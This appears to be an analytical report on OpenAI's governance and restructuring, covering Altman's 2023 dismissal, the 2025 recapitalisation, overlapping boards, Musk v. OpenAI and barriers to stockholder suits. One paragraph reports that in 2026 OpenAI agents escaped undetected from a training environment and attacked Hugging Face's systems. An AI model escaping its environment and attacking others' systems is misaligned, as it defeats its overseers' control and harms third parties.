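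### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's 2016 bylaws let a majority of the directors add or remove directors, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. By November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, came from outside the company. A majority was four, so the other four directors could remove Altman and Brockman only if they all agreed.

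The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. Fan and Nguyen, in a law journal article, quote its explanation that he was "not consistently candid" with it. OpenAI told employees that weekend that the dismissal was not a response to malfeasance or to the company's safety practices. Former director Toner testified in court in May 2026 that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. She also described a wider pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026).

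The board's legal power was clear. Investors had a share of the profits but no say over the board and, as Fortune (2023) reported, no warning before it fired Altman. Investors and employees could still put pressure on the board. Microsoft offered Altman a job almost immediately, according to Bloomberg Law. Hundreds of employees signed a letter asking the directors to resign, and Fortune (2023) reported that mass departures were likely within days. Employees also owned part of the business, so they would have lost money if it collapsed. Mira Murati, the interim chief executive, pushed to rehire Altman and Brockman, as Fortune (2023) recounts, but the board replaced her.

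Altman returned within days. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo is still on the board.

The directors could dismiss the chief executive but had no power to keep the staff. If most researchers had followed Altman to Microsoft, the charity would have controlled a company with little of value, and their research would have continued at a company with no charitable mission. A director loyal only to the mission could therefore have voted to reinstate him. The board also weakened its position by explaining its decision so little. Witnesses at a later trial said the board had followed bad legal advice, but Atkins (2026) reports that experts thought poor governance was the more likely cause.

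### From the first plan to the final one

In late 2024 investors provided $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless OpenAI converted to an ordinary ownership structure. That December OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation run the business while the non-profit funded work in health care, education and science. The non-profit would have kept some stock but lost control of the business.

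Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review in October, and California's, Rob Bonta, was also involved. In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the non-profit would stay in control after all. In a letter to Bonta's office, OpenAI (2025) said it had made this decision after consulting civic leaders and both attorneys general. It may also have wanted to protect itself from a takeover. In February, when Elon Musk was trying to take over OpenAI, Fortune (2025) had reported on special powers for the non-profit's board as a defence.

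Not For Private Gain replied that the power to elect directors would not be enough, because a public benefit corporation's directors have the same balancing duty whoever elects them. If the non-profit replaced a director who had put profit first, the new director might make the same choice. The group wanted the company's charter to put the mission above everything else. The attorneys general obtained this only for safety and security.

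### The conditions of October 2025

OpenAI completed the recapitalisation, as it called the restructuring, on 28 October 2025. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. The main conditions were these:

| Subject | Rule | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the company's directors | The foundation appoints them all and can remove them | Other stockholders can remove some too |
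| Safety and security decisions | The company's directors may consider only the mission | Other decisions follow the usual balancing duty |
| Releasing models | The foundation's safety and security committee can halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's risk thresholds | An unpublished 2024 board resolution defines some of its powers |
| The committee's chair | Sits on the foundation's board and not the company's, but can observe all company board meetings | Has no vote at the company |
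| Independence | Most of the company's directors must not be employees or have ties that could compromise their judgement | The company's board decides who qualifies |

The foundation's power over directors comes from its Class N stock. (Anthropic uses the same name for the non-voting stock it sells to partners such as Amazon.) The company also needs the foundation's written approval to sell itself, rewrite its mission or, with some exceptions, create new stock that votes for directors. The stock requirement stops the company from diluting the foundation's control in a financing.

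Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) reports that under the company's charter, stockholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. Such a vote would be hard to win without the support of the foundation, which held 26% of the stock at closing. If all shares vote equally, the other stockholders would have needed nine-tenths of the remaining shares, and could not have succeeded without Microsoft, which held about 27% of the stock. As the company sells more stock, the foundation's percentage falls and removal gets easier.

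The rule for safety decisions is much stricter than the balancing duty in section 365. When deciding whether to delay a model, Anthropic's directors can weigh the lost profit against the danger, but OpenAI's directors may not consider the stockholders' loss. They could still argue that the revenue from an early release would pay for research that serves the mission, and a judge would have trouble telling whether their real motive was profit. Not For Private Gain also criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering other decisions where profit and the mission can conflict, such as lobbying.

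This rule makes the wording of the mission more important. The Conversation reported that OpenAI's tax form for 2024 dropped the word "safely" from the mission. The change is troubling, but the attorneys general tied the rule to the mission in the non-profit's certificate, not the one on the tax form, and Delaware's announcement describes the certificate's mission as including safe development. The company must also publish and use the OpenAI Charter, a set of principles that includes a promise to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first. Not For Private Gain questions whether this promise is legally binding, because it is not in the company's certificate of incorporation.

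### What the charity gave up and what it received

The recapitalisation was also a trade between the charity and the people who had invested in its subsidiary or worked there. The charity gave up its claim to profits above the caps, its direct management of the business, and its exclusive right to govern AGI. In return it received the Class N stock, along with a 26% stake that OpenAI valued at about $130 billion, and a warrant to receive more shares later. Employees and other investors held the 47% that did not belong to the foundation or Microsoft.

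In the same deal that set Microsoft's shareholding, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud supplier, according to Fortune (2025). Anyone judging whether the deal was fair to the charity would have to consider these terms together with the division of the stock.

Altman had a conflict because he ran the business on the other side of the deal, although he owned no stock in it. The charity had no stockholders who could approve the deal. Its board approved it unanimously, on advice from independent financial advisers whom OpenAI's *Our structure* does not name. Jennings hired her own financial adviser, Moelis & Company, the bank whose founder's vetoes led to the *Moelis* litigation. Bonta agreed not to object, relying partly on OpenAI's representation that the terms were financially fair or reasonable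 to the non-profit. Delaware's announcement contains no valuation that outsiders could check.

A simplified example shows why people disagree about the price. Imagine that investors and employees were entitled to the first $1 trillion of the company's value and the charity to everything above that. (The real caps are not public.)

| Company's eventual value | Charity's share under the caps | Charity's share with 26% of the stock |
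|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

If the only possible outcomes were $500 billion and $5 trillion, the charity would have done better to keep the caps as long as the chance of $5 trillion was above about 5%. The warrant would hardly change this, because it pays only if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

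The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair exchange would have left the charity with more than half of the company, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. OpenAI points to the warrant in reply. It could also argue that without the new terms there would have been far less to share, because investors who faced a cap might have refused to provide the money. SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment two months after the deal. The charity's stake was also worth much more than the $30 billion reportedly under discussion in January 2025.

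The foundation's tax filing, which the press obtained in December 2026, valued its stock at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025 and its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Those rights are presumably the warrant. Outsiders cannot check the $26.8 billion figure without knowing how many shares the warrant covers and at what price. The public evidence shows that the charity received a great deal of money, but it is too limited to establish whether that was enough.

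### Directors who serve on both boards

In late October 2026 the foundation had 11 directors, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the deal's first year. Nine of them also sat on the company's board:

- Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards
- Sam Altman
- Adam D'Angelo
- Sue Desmond-Hellmann
- Paul Nakasone
- Adebayo Ogunlesi
- Nicole Seligman
- David Vélez and Robin Vince, two bank executives whom the OpenAI Foundation added to both boards in July 2026

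The other two, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, serve only the foundation and attend the company's board meetings as non-voting observers. Kolter chairs the safety committee. Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, joined the board and the committee on 9 September.

Christiano's appointment came about seven weeks before Delaware's one-year deadline for having at least two foundation directors who are not on the company's board. This condition is now met. California's wording is slightly different and calls for "at least one current NFP [non-profit] director", besides the committee's chair, to serve only on the foundation's board. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, a newcomer doesn't qualify. *OpenAI Report Card* still accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement, but calls it the bare minimum. That reading makes sense because a newcomer who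 has never sat on the company's board is at least as independent of it as someone who has just left.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He adds that by joining he is not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices.

OpenAI says that the overlap avoids "fragmented governance" and keeps the mission and commercial success advancing together. Directors who know the business can also supervise it better. But each of the nine is a dual fiduciary, like the Signal officers on UOP's board. Suppose the company wants to raise $50 billion by selling stock with the right to vote for directors, a sale that needs the foundation's approval. The nine would decide for the company that it needs the money, then decide for the foundation whether to accept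 weaker control. If they abstained from the foundation's vote, only Kolter and Christiano would decide. The attorneys general responded with yearly training on the two sets of duties. This may make directors more aware of the conflict, but it can't remove the conflict.

The overlap could also weaken the safety committee. If the committee halted a profitable release, the foundation's full board could presumably appoint new members to it. The foundation must notify California's attorney general before making material changes to the committee's authority, but it doesn't need his consent. He could still sue directors who weakened the committee to protect profits.

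Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the foundation a reason to favour speed. The foundation's 26% stake probably matters more from day to day, since a delay that cost the company $1 billion would cost the foundation about $260 million. The warrant's value depends on the share price in about 2040, so a delay of a few months now might make little difference to it.

Dismissing Altman would be harder today than in 2023. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk, found that bylaws adopted in October 2025 require two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors to vote for his dismissal, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). If the company's board consists of the nine people listed above, six of the eight non-employee directors would have to agree, so any three could block it. Six of the 11 directors on the foundation's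 board could get around this by replacing the objectors on the company's board, assuming an ordinary majority is enough, and the new directors could then vote him out. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) considered another dismissal possible in theory but extremely unlikely, because Altman now has much more influence over the non-profit's board.

### The foundation as a controlling stockholder

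The foundation counts as a controlling stockholder under Delaware's amended statute because it can choose the whole board, even though it owns only about a quarter of the stock. It is less certain whether Anthropic's trust counts as one.

This matters when the foundation and the company want different things. Under a services agreement, the company must give the foundation reasonable access to its research, models and staff without charge, and the foundation's board makes the final decision on what is reasonable. If the foundation also wanted the company to donate $2 billion to its health programme, the other stockholders would bear about $1.5 billion of the cost.

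A committee of disinterested directors could normally bring such a deal within a safe harbour. But if all the company's directors also sit on the foundation's board, they owe loyalty to the foundation as the deal's recipient, and a court would probably not consider any of them disinterested. The company would have to appoint new directors, rely on a stockholder vote, or prove that the deal is fair. The overlap creates legal risk for the foundation as well as for investors.

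### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued in 2024. He accused Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of "stealing a charity" by building a for-profit business. Shortly before the trial, he also asked for Altman's removal as chief executive, and OpenAI objected that the request came too late (Perlman, 2026, *OpenAI Says Musk Remedy Shift Leaves 'No Case Left To Try'*).

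The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that at the three-week trial in Oakland, California, a former safety employee, an expert on non-profits and a director who had voted to dismiss Altman each suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission. OpenAI's lawyers answered that it had never made a binding promise to remain purely a non-profit, and that advanced AI was too expensive to develop without investors.

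On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the case. The cut-off dates for the three claims were August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022, and the jury found that any harm to Musk had happened before those dates, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. International Business Times' *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* explains that the court did not have to decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding commitments.

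Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but it is unclear whether he has filed. His company xAI filed an appeal there in 2026, in a separate case about data-centre trade secrets. Neither attorney general was a party to Musk's suit, and the verdict does not stop them from enforcing the charity's duties.

### Can the attorneys general make the charity use its power?

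Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the foundation's control "illusory" because there was no evidence of it "ever imposing its values on the for-profit", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The board did try to assert itself in 2023, but its defeat supports his broader point. Public Citizen had earlier argued in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI had clearly been operating as a for-profit enterprise since at least November 2023.

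*OpenAI Report Card* also doubts that the directors are independent enough. It notes that D'Angelo, like Altman, owns stock in Cerebras, and that Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner. D'Angelo would have a conflict in dealings with Cerebras, and Taylor in dealings with Sierra, but these ties don't disqualify them from every decision.

In *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), OpenAI's chairman argues that the mission and commercial success support each other, because the more the company is worth, the more the foundation can spend on curing diseases and making society resilient to AI. The foundation has committed $25 billion to those causes and in March 2026 pledged at least $1 billion within a year. These commitments answer the complaint that the charity was inactive, but not the concern about control, because a foundation can give away billions without ever challenging the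 company it owns.

The attorneys general now have better ways to get information about the company. The company must publish an annual report on its mission, and its senior managers must be available to meet California's officials every quarter. The foundation must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights, and California can hire experts at the foundation's expense to review the proposal. If the two sides disagree about the memorandum, a San Francisco court decides.

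In 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped undetected from a training environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California attorney general's office announced an investigation that September. If it covers only the company's security, it will resemble any other inquiry into a technology firm. But the state can also ask what the foundation's safety committee knew and whether it had enough staff to act. Those questions concern the charity's directors and their duty to the public.

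## Who can sue, and what stands in the way

State attorneys general can sue a charity's directors, but at a for-profit company stockholders usually have to enforce directors' duties themselves. A stockholder who suspects a breach has to find evidence, establish a right to sue and survive a motion to dismiss before a judge will decide whether a deal was fair.

### Whose claim it is

Stockholders can sue directly and keep what they recover if directors harm them personally, for example by misleading them before a vote. If directors harm the company, the claim belongs to the company, so a stockholder can pursue it only through a derivative suit, and any damages normally go to the company.

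In *Brookfield* (2021), the Delaware Supreme Court treated a dilution claim over an underpriced insider financing as the company's, because the company had sold its stock for too little. It did so even though such a financing seems to harm the other holders personally by shrinking their stakes. Wechkin and Ferraro report in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Stockholder Claims as Derivative, Unripe, and Untimely* that the Court of Chancery followed *Brookfield* in April 2026, when it dismissed all 12 claims in a suit against the company Jenzabar on this and other grounds.

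Suppose an engineer owns 0.01% of a private AI developer, and insiders underpaid the company by $100 million for new stock. If a derivative suit recovers the full amount, the engineer's shares gain about $10,000 in value, too little to justify spending millions on lawyers. So a law firm usually bears the cost of the case and asks the court for part of the recovery if it wins.

### Getting the company's records

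Section 220 of the Delaware statute lets stockholders inspect company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating wrongdoing or valuing their shares. The stockholder sends a written demand under oath and can go to court if the company refuses or does not reply within five business days. Courts enforce these requirements strictly. According to McCarter & English's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Strict Enforcement of Section 220 Procedural Requirements*, a stockholder can lose the right to inspect by failing to verify the final version of the demand or by suing too early.

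To inspect a company's records for suspected wrongdoing, a stockholder needs only a "credible basis" for the suspicion, the lowest burden of proof in Delaware law. *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (Holmes, Crough and colleagues, 2025) describes a July 2025 ruling in which the Delaware Supreme Court accepted ongoing lawsuits and investigations as a basis for inspecting Amazon's records. In March 2026 a divided court also accepted sufficiently reliable hearsay in a case against Paramount (A&O Shearman, *Del. Supreme Court Expands Section 220 Evidence Rules*, 2026). The stockholder in that case had relied on news articles with anonymous sources, so reliable press coverage of a private AI developer might be enough to justify an inspection.

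The 2025 bill that created the section 144 safe harbours also limited which company records stockholders can inspect. The amended text, reproduced by Counsel Stack, lists records including the charter, board minutes, papers given to the board, three years of annual accounts and directors' independence questionnaires, but not emails. A judge can order most other records only if the stockholder has a "compelling need" for them and proves, to a higher standard than civil cases usually require, that the investigation depends on them.

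When Dayforce, a payroll software company, agreed to a $12.3 billion sale, it told its stockholders that no executive had discussed a future job with the buyer before signing. But the day after the announcement, its chief executive posted that "This will continue to be fun!!" In *City of Pontiac Police and Fire Retirement System v. Dayforce, Inc.*, Mitchell (2026), a magistrate in the Court of Chancery, found a credible basis for investigating but refused to make the company hand over informal messages about the chief executive's job. The stockholders got only the financial forecasts that the board had reviewed.

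Many employees of private AI developers hold options or unvested stock units, but section 220 gives them inspection rights only if they already own stock. Those who do own stock may have signed away these rights. A charter cannot remove them, but a clear agreement with an individual stockholder probably can, as Laster (2023) noted in *New Enterprise Associates 14, L.P., et al. v. Rich, et al.* A private company also doesn't have to publish accounts or explain its deals with insiders, so employees may never learn that insiders bought stock or what they paid.

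Even a large stockholder can lack basic information. Unation's former chief executive, who was also its largest stockholder, alleged that the company had cut him off from financial information, according to A&O Shearman's *Court Of Chancery Issues First Decision Interpreting Amended Section 220* (2026). Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets Senate Bill 21's Amended Books and Records* reports that he became worried when Unation offered stock at half the price he had paid. He won an inspection order in December 2025 after the company failed to appear in court.

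### Asking the board to sue

The board manages the company's legal claims along with its other assets, so a stockholder must either ask the directors to bring a claim or show that asking would be futile. If independent directors consider the request and refuse, the business judgement rule usually protects their refusal, so most plaintiffs argue futility.

The judge considers each director in office when the suit begins, and asks whether that director:

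- received a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct
- faces a substantial likelihood of liability for it
- lacks independence from someone who received such a benefit or faces such liability

If the answer to any of these questions is yes for at least half the directors, the stockholder can sue without first asking the board to bring the claim. That means three directors on a six-member board and four on a seven-member board. The stockholder has to allege specific facts about each of these directors, usually before getting to question any of them.

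Showing demand futility is harder at a listed company. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Applies Section 144 Heightened Independence Presumption* (2026) reports that the court in *Ayers v. Foley* also applied the new presumption of independence to futility. A stockholder of Anthropic would now have to overcome that presumption.

### The Ayala suit

Ayala Pharmaceuticals, which developed cancer treatments, was close to bankruptcy in November 2023. Two venture investors, Israel Biotech and Arkin, owned about 36% of its stock. They and another stockholder offered to lend Ayala up to $4 million through notes that would convert into stock at half the market price. They also wanted warrants to buy more stock at a discount. Outside investors had shown interest in providing up to $15 million at a 20% discount.

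The board approved the insiders' offer that day and let them lend about $5.5 million more on similar terms. At half price, $4 million buys $8 million worth of stock, whereas it would have bought $5 million worth at a 20% discount. But the outsiders had not committed, and Ayala urgently needed cash. Three months later, two days after Ayala announced a sale of its assets, the two investors used their conversion rights and warrants, which raised their combined stake above 80%.

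Marstrand Partners, another stockholder, sued on Ayala's behalf without first asking the board. Kathaleen McCormick, who heads the Delaware Court of Chancery, dismissed the case, *Marstrand Partners, L.P. v. Israel Biotech Fund I, L.P.*, in May 2026. Marstrand needed to disqualify five of the nine directors. The defendants conceded three (Israel Biotech's two co-founders and an Arkin executive), and Marstrand conceded that four others were impartial. Marstrand therefore had to disqualify both remaining directors, Robert Spiegel and Murray Goldberg.

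Israel Biotech had put both men on the board and described them as its "Venture Advisors". One of its founders told a journalist in 2019 that these advisers had "skin in the game", and Ayala's filings suggested that both men had invested in an Israel Biotech fund. McCormick found this too vague because Marstrand had not alleged how much they had invested. The complaint also did not state whether they had voted on the notes.

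Each man also received $70,000 when the asset sale closed, but Marstrand had not alleged that the payment was excessive or that it mattered to them. Sidley's *Concessions and Particularity* points out that three of the directors whom Marstrand accepted as impartial received the same amount.

McCormick therefore never considered whether the notes were fair. Ayala was not an AI developer, but the same rule would apply to a suit over insider notes at a Delaware AI company. Venture funds often fill board seats with industry veterans, and a plaintiff would need to know how much those directors had invested in the fund, which an independence questionnaire might reveal. But if a private developer has never asked its directors to complete one, a stockholder who wants other records instead must meet the compelling-need test. Judges can order a substitute more easily if the company is listed.

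### What directors have to pay

A Delaware company's charter can exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness. As Laster explained, the exemption can also cover recklessness, because Delaware corporate law treats recklessness as a form of gross negligence. It does not cover disloyalty, bad faith or improper personal profit, and a judge can still block a deal. Since 2022, charters have also been able to protect senior officers, but not in derivative suits, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf. If an AI developer's chief executive carelessly costs the company $1 billion, the company can still claim damages from that executive.

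Indemnification means that the company covers a director's costs in a lawsuit. If the director acted in good faith, the company can generally pay the legal fees, settlement or judgment in a suit brought by outsiders. In a derivative suit it can pay only the expenses, because otherwise it would be returning the damages the director paid it. The company can also advance legal fees during the case if the director promises to repay them if it turns out that the company may not cover them.

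Insurance covers much of the remaining liability. A Delaware company may insure its directors even against liabilities it could not indemnify, including derivative settlements. Policies usually exclude fraud and illegal profits only after a court's final finding, which gives defendants a reason to settle before judgment. Directors who did not personally profit therefore very rarely pay damages themselves.

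### Buying out the plaintiff

A derivative plaintiff normally has to own stock from the time of the alleged wrong until the suit ends. Stockholders who sell their shares, or must exchange them for cash in a merger, lose the right to continue the suit. The claim stays with the company, which may by then belong to the people accused of harming it.

A dispute at the biotechnology company Aurion shows how a defendant can buy out a plaintiff. Two of its investors, Alcon and Deerfield, disagreed over whether the company should go public. In June 2024 every director except Alcon's designee voted to let a special committee pursue an offering, but the committee postponed it on 6 February 2025. Eight days later, Alcon bought stock from a third investor and became the majority stockholder.

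The board's chairman resigned on 16 February. Six minutes later, Alcon and the third investor replaced another director, which gave Alcon's designees three of the six remaining seats. They also dissolved the special committee and required a majority vote of the board for any financing.

Deerfield sued, partly on Aurion's behalf, and settled in March. Alcon bought Deerfield's preferred stock and convertible notes, which raised Alcon's stake in Aurion to 99%. The court approved the settlement but left other stockholders free to bring Aurion's claims again.

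David Rostov, Aurion's co-founder and former finance chief, then sued for $700 million, according to Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses $700 Million Derivative Suit*. McCormick dismissed all six claims in June 2026 in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Rostov v. Alcon Research, LLC*. Rostov did not dispute the committee's independence. The committee had postponed the offering before Alcon took control, and he alleged no facts showing that Alcon had blocked a later offering.

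Aurion's charter protected the directors from damages for carelessness, so Rostov needed facts suggesting that each had acted in bad faith. His main evidence was that Alcon's designee had told the board that "we" were voting against the offering. McCormick held that the word "we" was not enough, and that the chairman had been free to resign. She also rejected the claim that Deerfield had betrayed the other holders by settling, because the settlement had not extinguished the company's claims.

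The other holders kept their legal rights, but the buyout made those rights much less valuable. If Alcon had paid Aurion $700 million in damages, Alcon would have owned 99% of the company receiving the money, and the other holders' shares would have gained about $7 million in value.

The same thing could happen at a private AI developer, although Aurion does not develop AI either. The investor best able to pay for a lawsuit may also be the easiest to buy out, and employees would then have to continue the suit without that investor's money or access to information.

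### Agreements not to sue

Investors can also agree in advance to give up some of their right to sue. In *New Enterprise Associates*, venture funds had put almost $39 million into Fugue, a cloud security start-up. By early 2021 the company was short of cash and had failed to find a buyer, but the funds declined to invest more. An investor, George Rich, led a group that provided about $8 million. In return, the funds and other holders signed an agreement to support any future sale that met eight criteria. They also promised not to sue Rich or his associates over such a sale, even for breach of fiduciary duty.

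A potential buyer contacted Fugue that June. The two independent directors resigned in July, and the remaining three, including Rich, approved another sale of preferred stock at the old price. Rich and a second director bought some of the stock, and all three directors received large option grants. Fugue later sold for $120 million. The funds sued because the sale paid them nothing for the company's claims over the cheap stock and ended their right to pursue those claims.

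Laster held that the promise not to sue was valid in principle because it covered a specific kind of sale, and the experienced investors who signed it understood the terms, could have refused and received something in return. He relied partly on a 2021 Delaware Supreme Court decision about Carlyle's sale of Authentix. That decision let investors waive their right to have a judge value their shares. But the promise could not protect Rich's group from liability for intentional harm. The funds had alleged facts suggesting bad faith, so the case continued.

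Courts would not enforce a promise never to sue for any breach of duty, and they probably would not enforce even a narrow one against small public investors. Hinckley Allen's *Delaware Court Decision Highlights That Covenants Not to Sue in Drag Along* adds that courts may not enforce such promises against employees who receive stock as an incentive. An AI developer could therefore rely more safely on a narrow promise from a venture fund than on the same promise in an engineer's option agreement.

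### Minimum holdings in Texas

In Delaware, one share is generally enough to bring a derivative suit, although section 367 sets a minimum holding for suits over how a public benefit corporation balances competing interests. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 29* (2025) lets a listed company set a minimum holding for derivative plaintiffs of up to 3% of its shares. A private company with at least 500 shareholders can do the same if it opts in to the state's statutory business judgement rule. Shareholders who agree to act together can combine their holdings to meet the minimum.

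At a company worth $1 trillion, 3% is $30 billion. To reach that amount, an engineer with $3 million of stock would need 9,999 colleagues with equal holdings to join the suit.

SpaceX has adopted the 3% minimum. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026), by law professor Mohsen Manesh, put the required stake at about $37 billion, based on a valuation of $1.25 trillion. At SpaceX's early December value of $1.9 trillion, the stake would be $57 billion. The bylaws also prohibit class actions, so shareholders with direct claims must sue individually.

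Fortune (2026) concluded that only Elon Musk would probably own enough SpaceX stock to bring a derivative suit. This is slightly exaggerated, because funds connected with the director Antonio Gracias also own enough, at about 4%. But Gracias is very unlikely to sue over SpaceX's purchase of xAI, because he had an interest in the deal himself.

A federal court enforced the Texas rule in March 2026 when it dismissed Vladimir Gusinsky's suit against the directors of Southwest Airlines. Gusinsky owned 100 of the company's roughly 491 million shares when he sued, according to Gibson Dunn's *Federal Court Enforces Texas SB 29 To Bar Derivative Suits* (2026). He had written to the board before Southwest adopted its ownership minimum, but Foley & Lardner's *Gusinsky v. Reynolds and What SB 29 Means for Texas Corporate Law* explains that a letter does not count as starting a suit.

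Texas also makes it harder to gather evidence before suing. A listed company can refuse a shareholder's request to inspect its records if it reasonably decides that the request is connected with a derivative suit the shareholder is expected to bring. The shareholder can still ask a court to order the inspection, but the records open to inspection generally exclude emails and text messages.

### Do the barriers stop the wrong suits?

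The case for these barriers is that small shareholders bear almost none of the cost of a bad lawsuit. If Southwest spent $10 million on its defence, Gusinsky's share would be about $2, and if the company recovered $100 million, he would gain only about $20. His lawyers would therefore have far more at stake than he did and might settle a weak case for a fee. Holmes and colleagues complain that some inspection demands had become almost as broad as the full exchange of evidence in a lawsuit. The judge in Gusinsky's case called the public interest behind the Texas law "strong".

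Critics reply that without small plaintiffs, there may be nobody to enforce the duties. Officials from New York and California raised this concern about SpaceX, according to Fortune. The stockholder whose suit led the Court of Chancery to cancel Musk's 2018 pay package owned nine Tesla shares. The judge found after a trial that the process was unfair, and under a 3% ownership requirement that trial would probably never have taken place. Supporters of the Texas law can point to the same case, since the Delaware Supreme Court later restored the package.

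The 3% minimum holding is harder to defend than the other barriers because it blocks suits regardless of their merit. A small holder with strong evidence can get past the demand rule and the limits on inspection, although *Ayala* shows how difficult that is. At a trillion-dollar developer, the few holders who can meet the minimum may be founders or large business partners, whose own deals with the company are the ones most likely to need a challenge.
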